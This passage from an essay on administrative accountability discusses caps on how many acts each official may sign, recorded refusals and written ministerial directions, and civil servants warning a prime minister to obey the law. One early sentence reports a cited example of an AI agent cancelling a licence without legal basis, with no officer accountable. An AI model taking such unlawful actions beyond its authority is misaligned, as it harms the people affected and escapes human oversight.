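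Limiting how many acts each signer may approve would protect the time needed to read them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents now act at a speed and volume that no accountable official can review act by act. In one of its examples, an agent cancels a licence on a basis the law doesn't support, and nobody can show that any officer made the decision. If a signer must spend 30 minutes on each act and has two hours a day for this work, they can approve four acts a day, or 1,000 in a working year of 250 days. An office that issues 10,000 acts a year would need ten signers.

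But if there are ten signers, a superior who is refused by one can ask another, so a volume limit partly undoes the benefit of a single named signer. It would also make people wait longer for benefits and licences, and the delay would harm many of them more than a rare mistake would. A government could keep the limit for detentions, wiretaps and prosecutions and check a random sample of everything else.

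A recorded refusal or written direction would be especially useful against endless redrafting. If the system had to keep every version and every objection, a superior could not present an eleventh draft as if the signer had not objected to the first ten. A minister who still wanted the act could order it in writing, as in Britain, without making the official vouch for it. One drawback is that some officials will ask for directions mainly to protect themselves, and others will give less candid advice if they expect it to become public. Another is that a direction leaves the policy in place, as it did in Rycroft's case with the Rwanda plan.

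Officials can sometimes prevent the dispute by speaking up earlier. Yong (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, describes how British civil servants repeatedly warned Boris Johnson and his advisers to obey the law and told them the consequences of breaking it. Johnson eventually complied. This kind of persuasion depends on officials who know the law well and can get a meeting with the prime minister.
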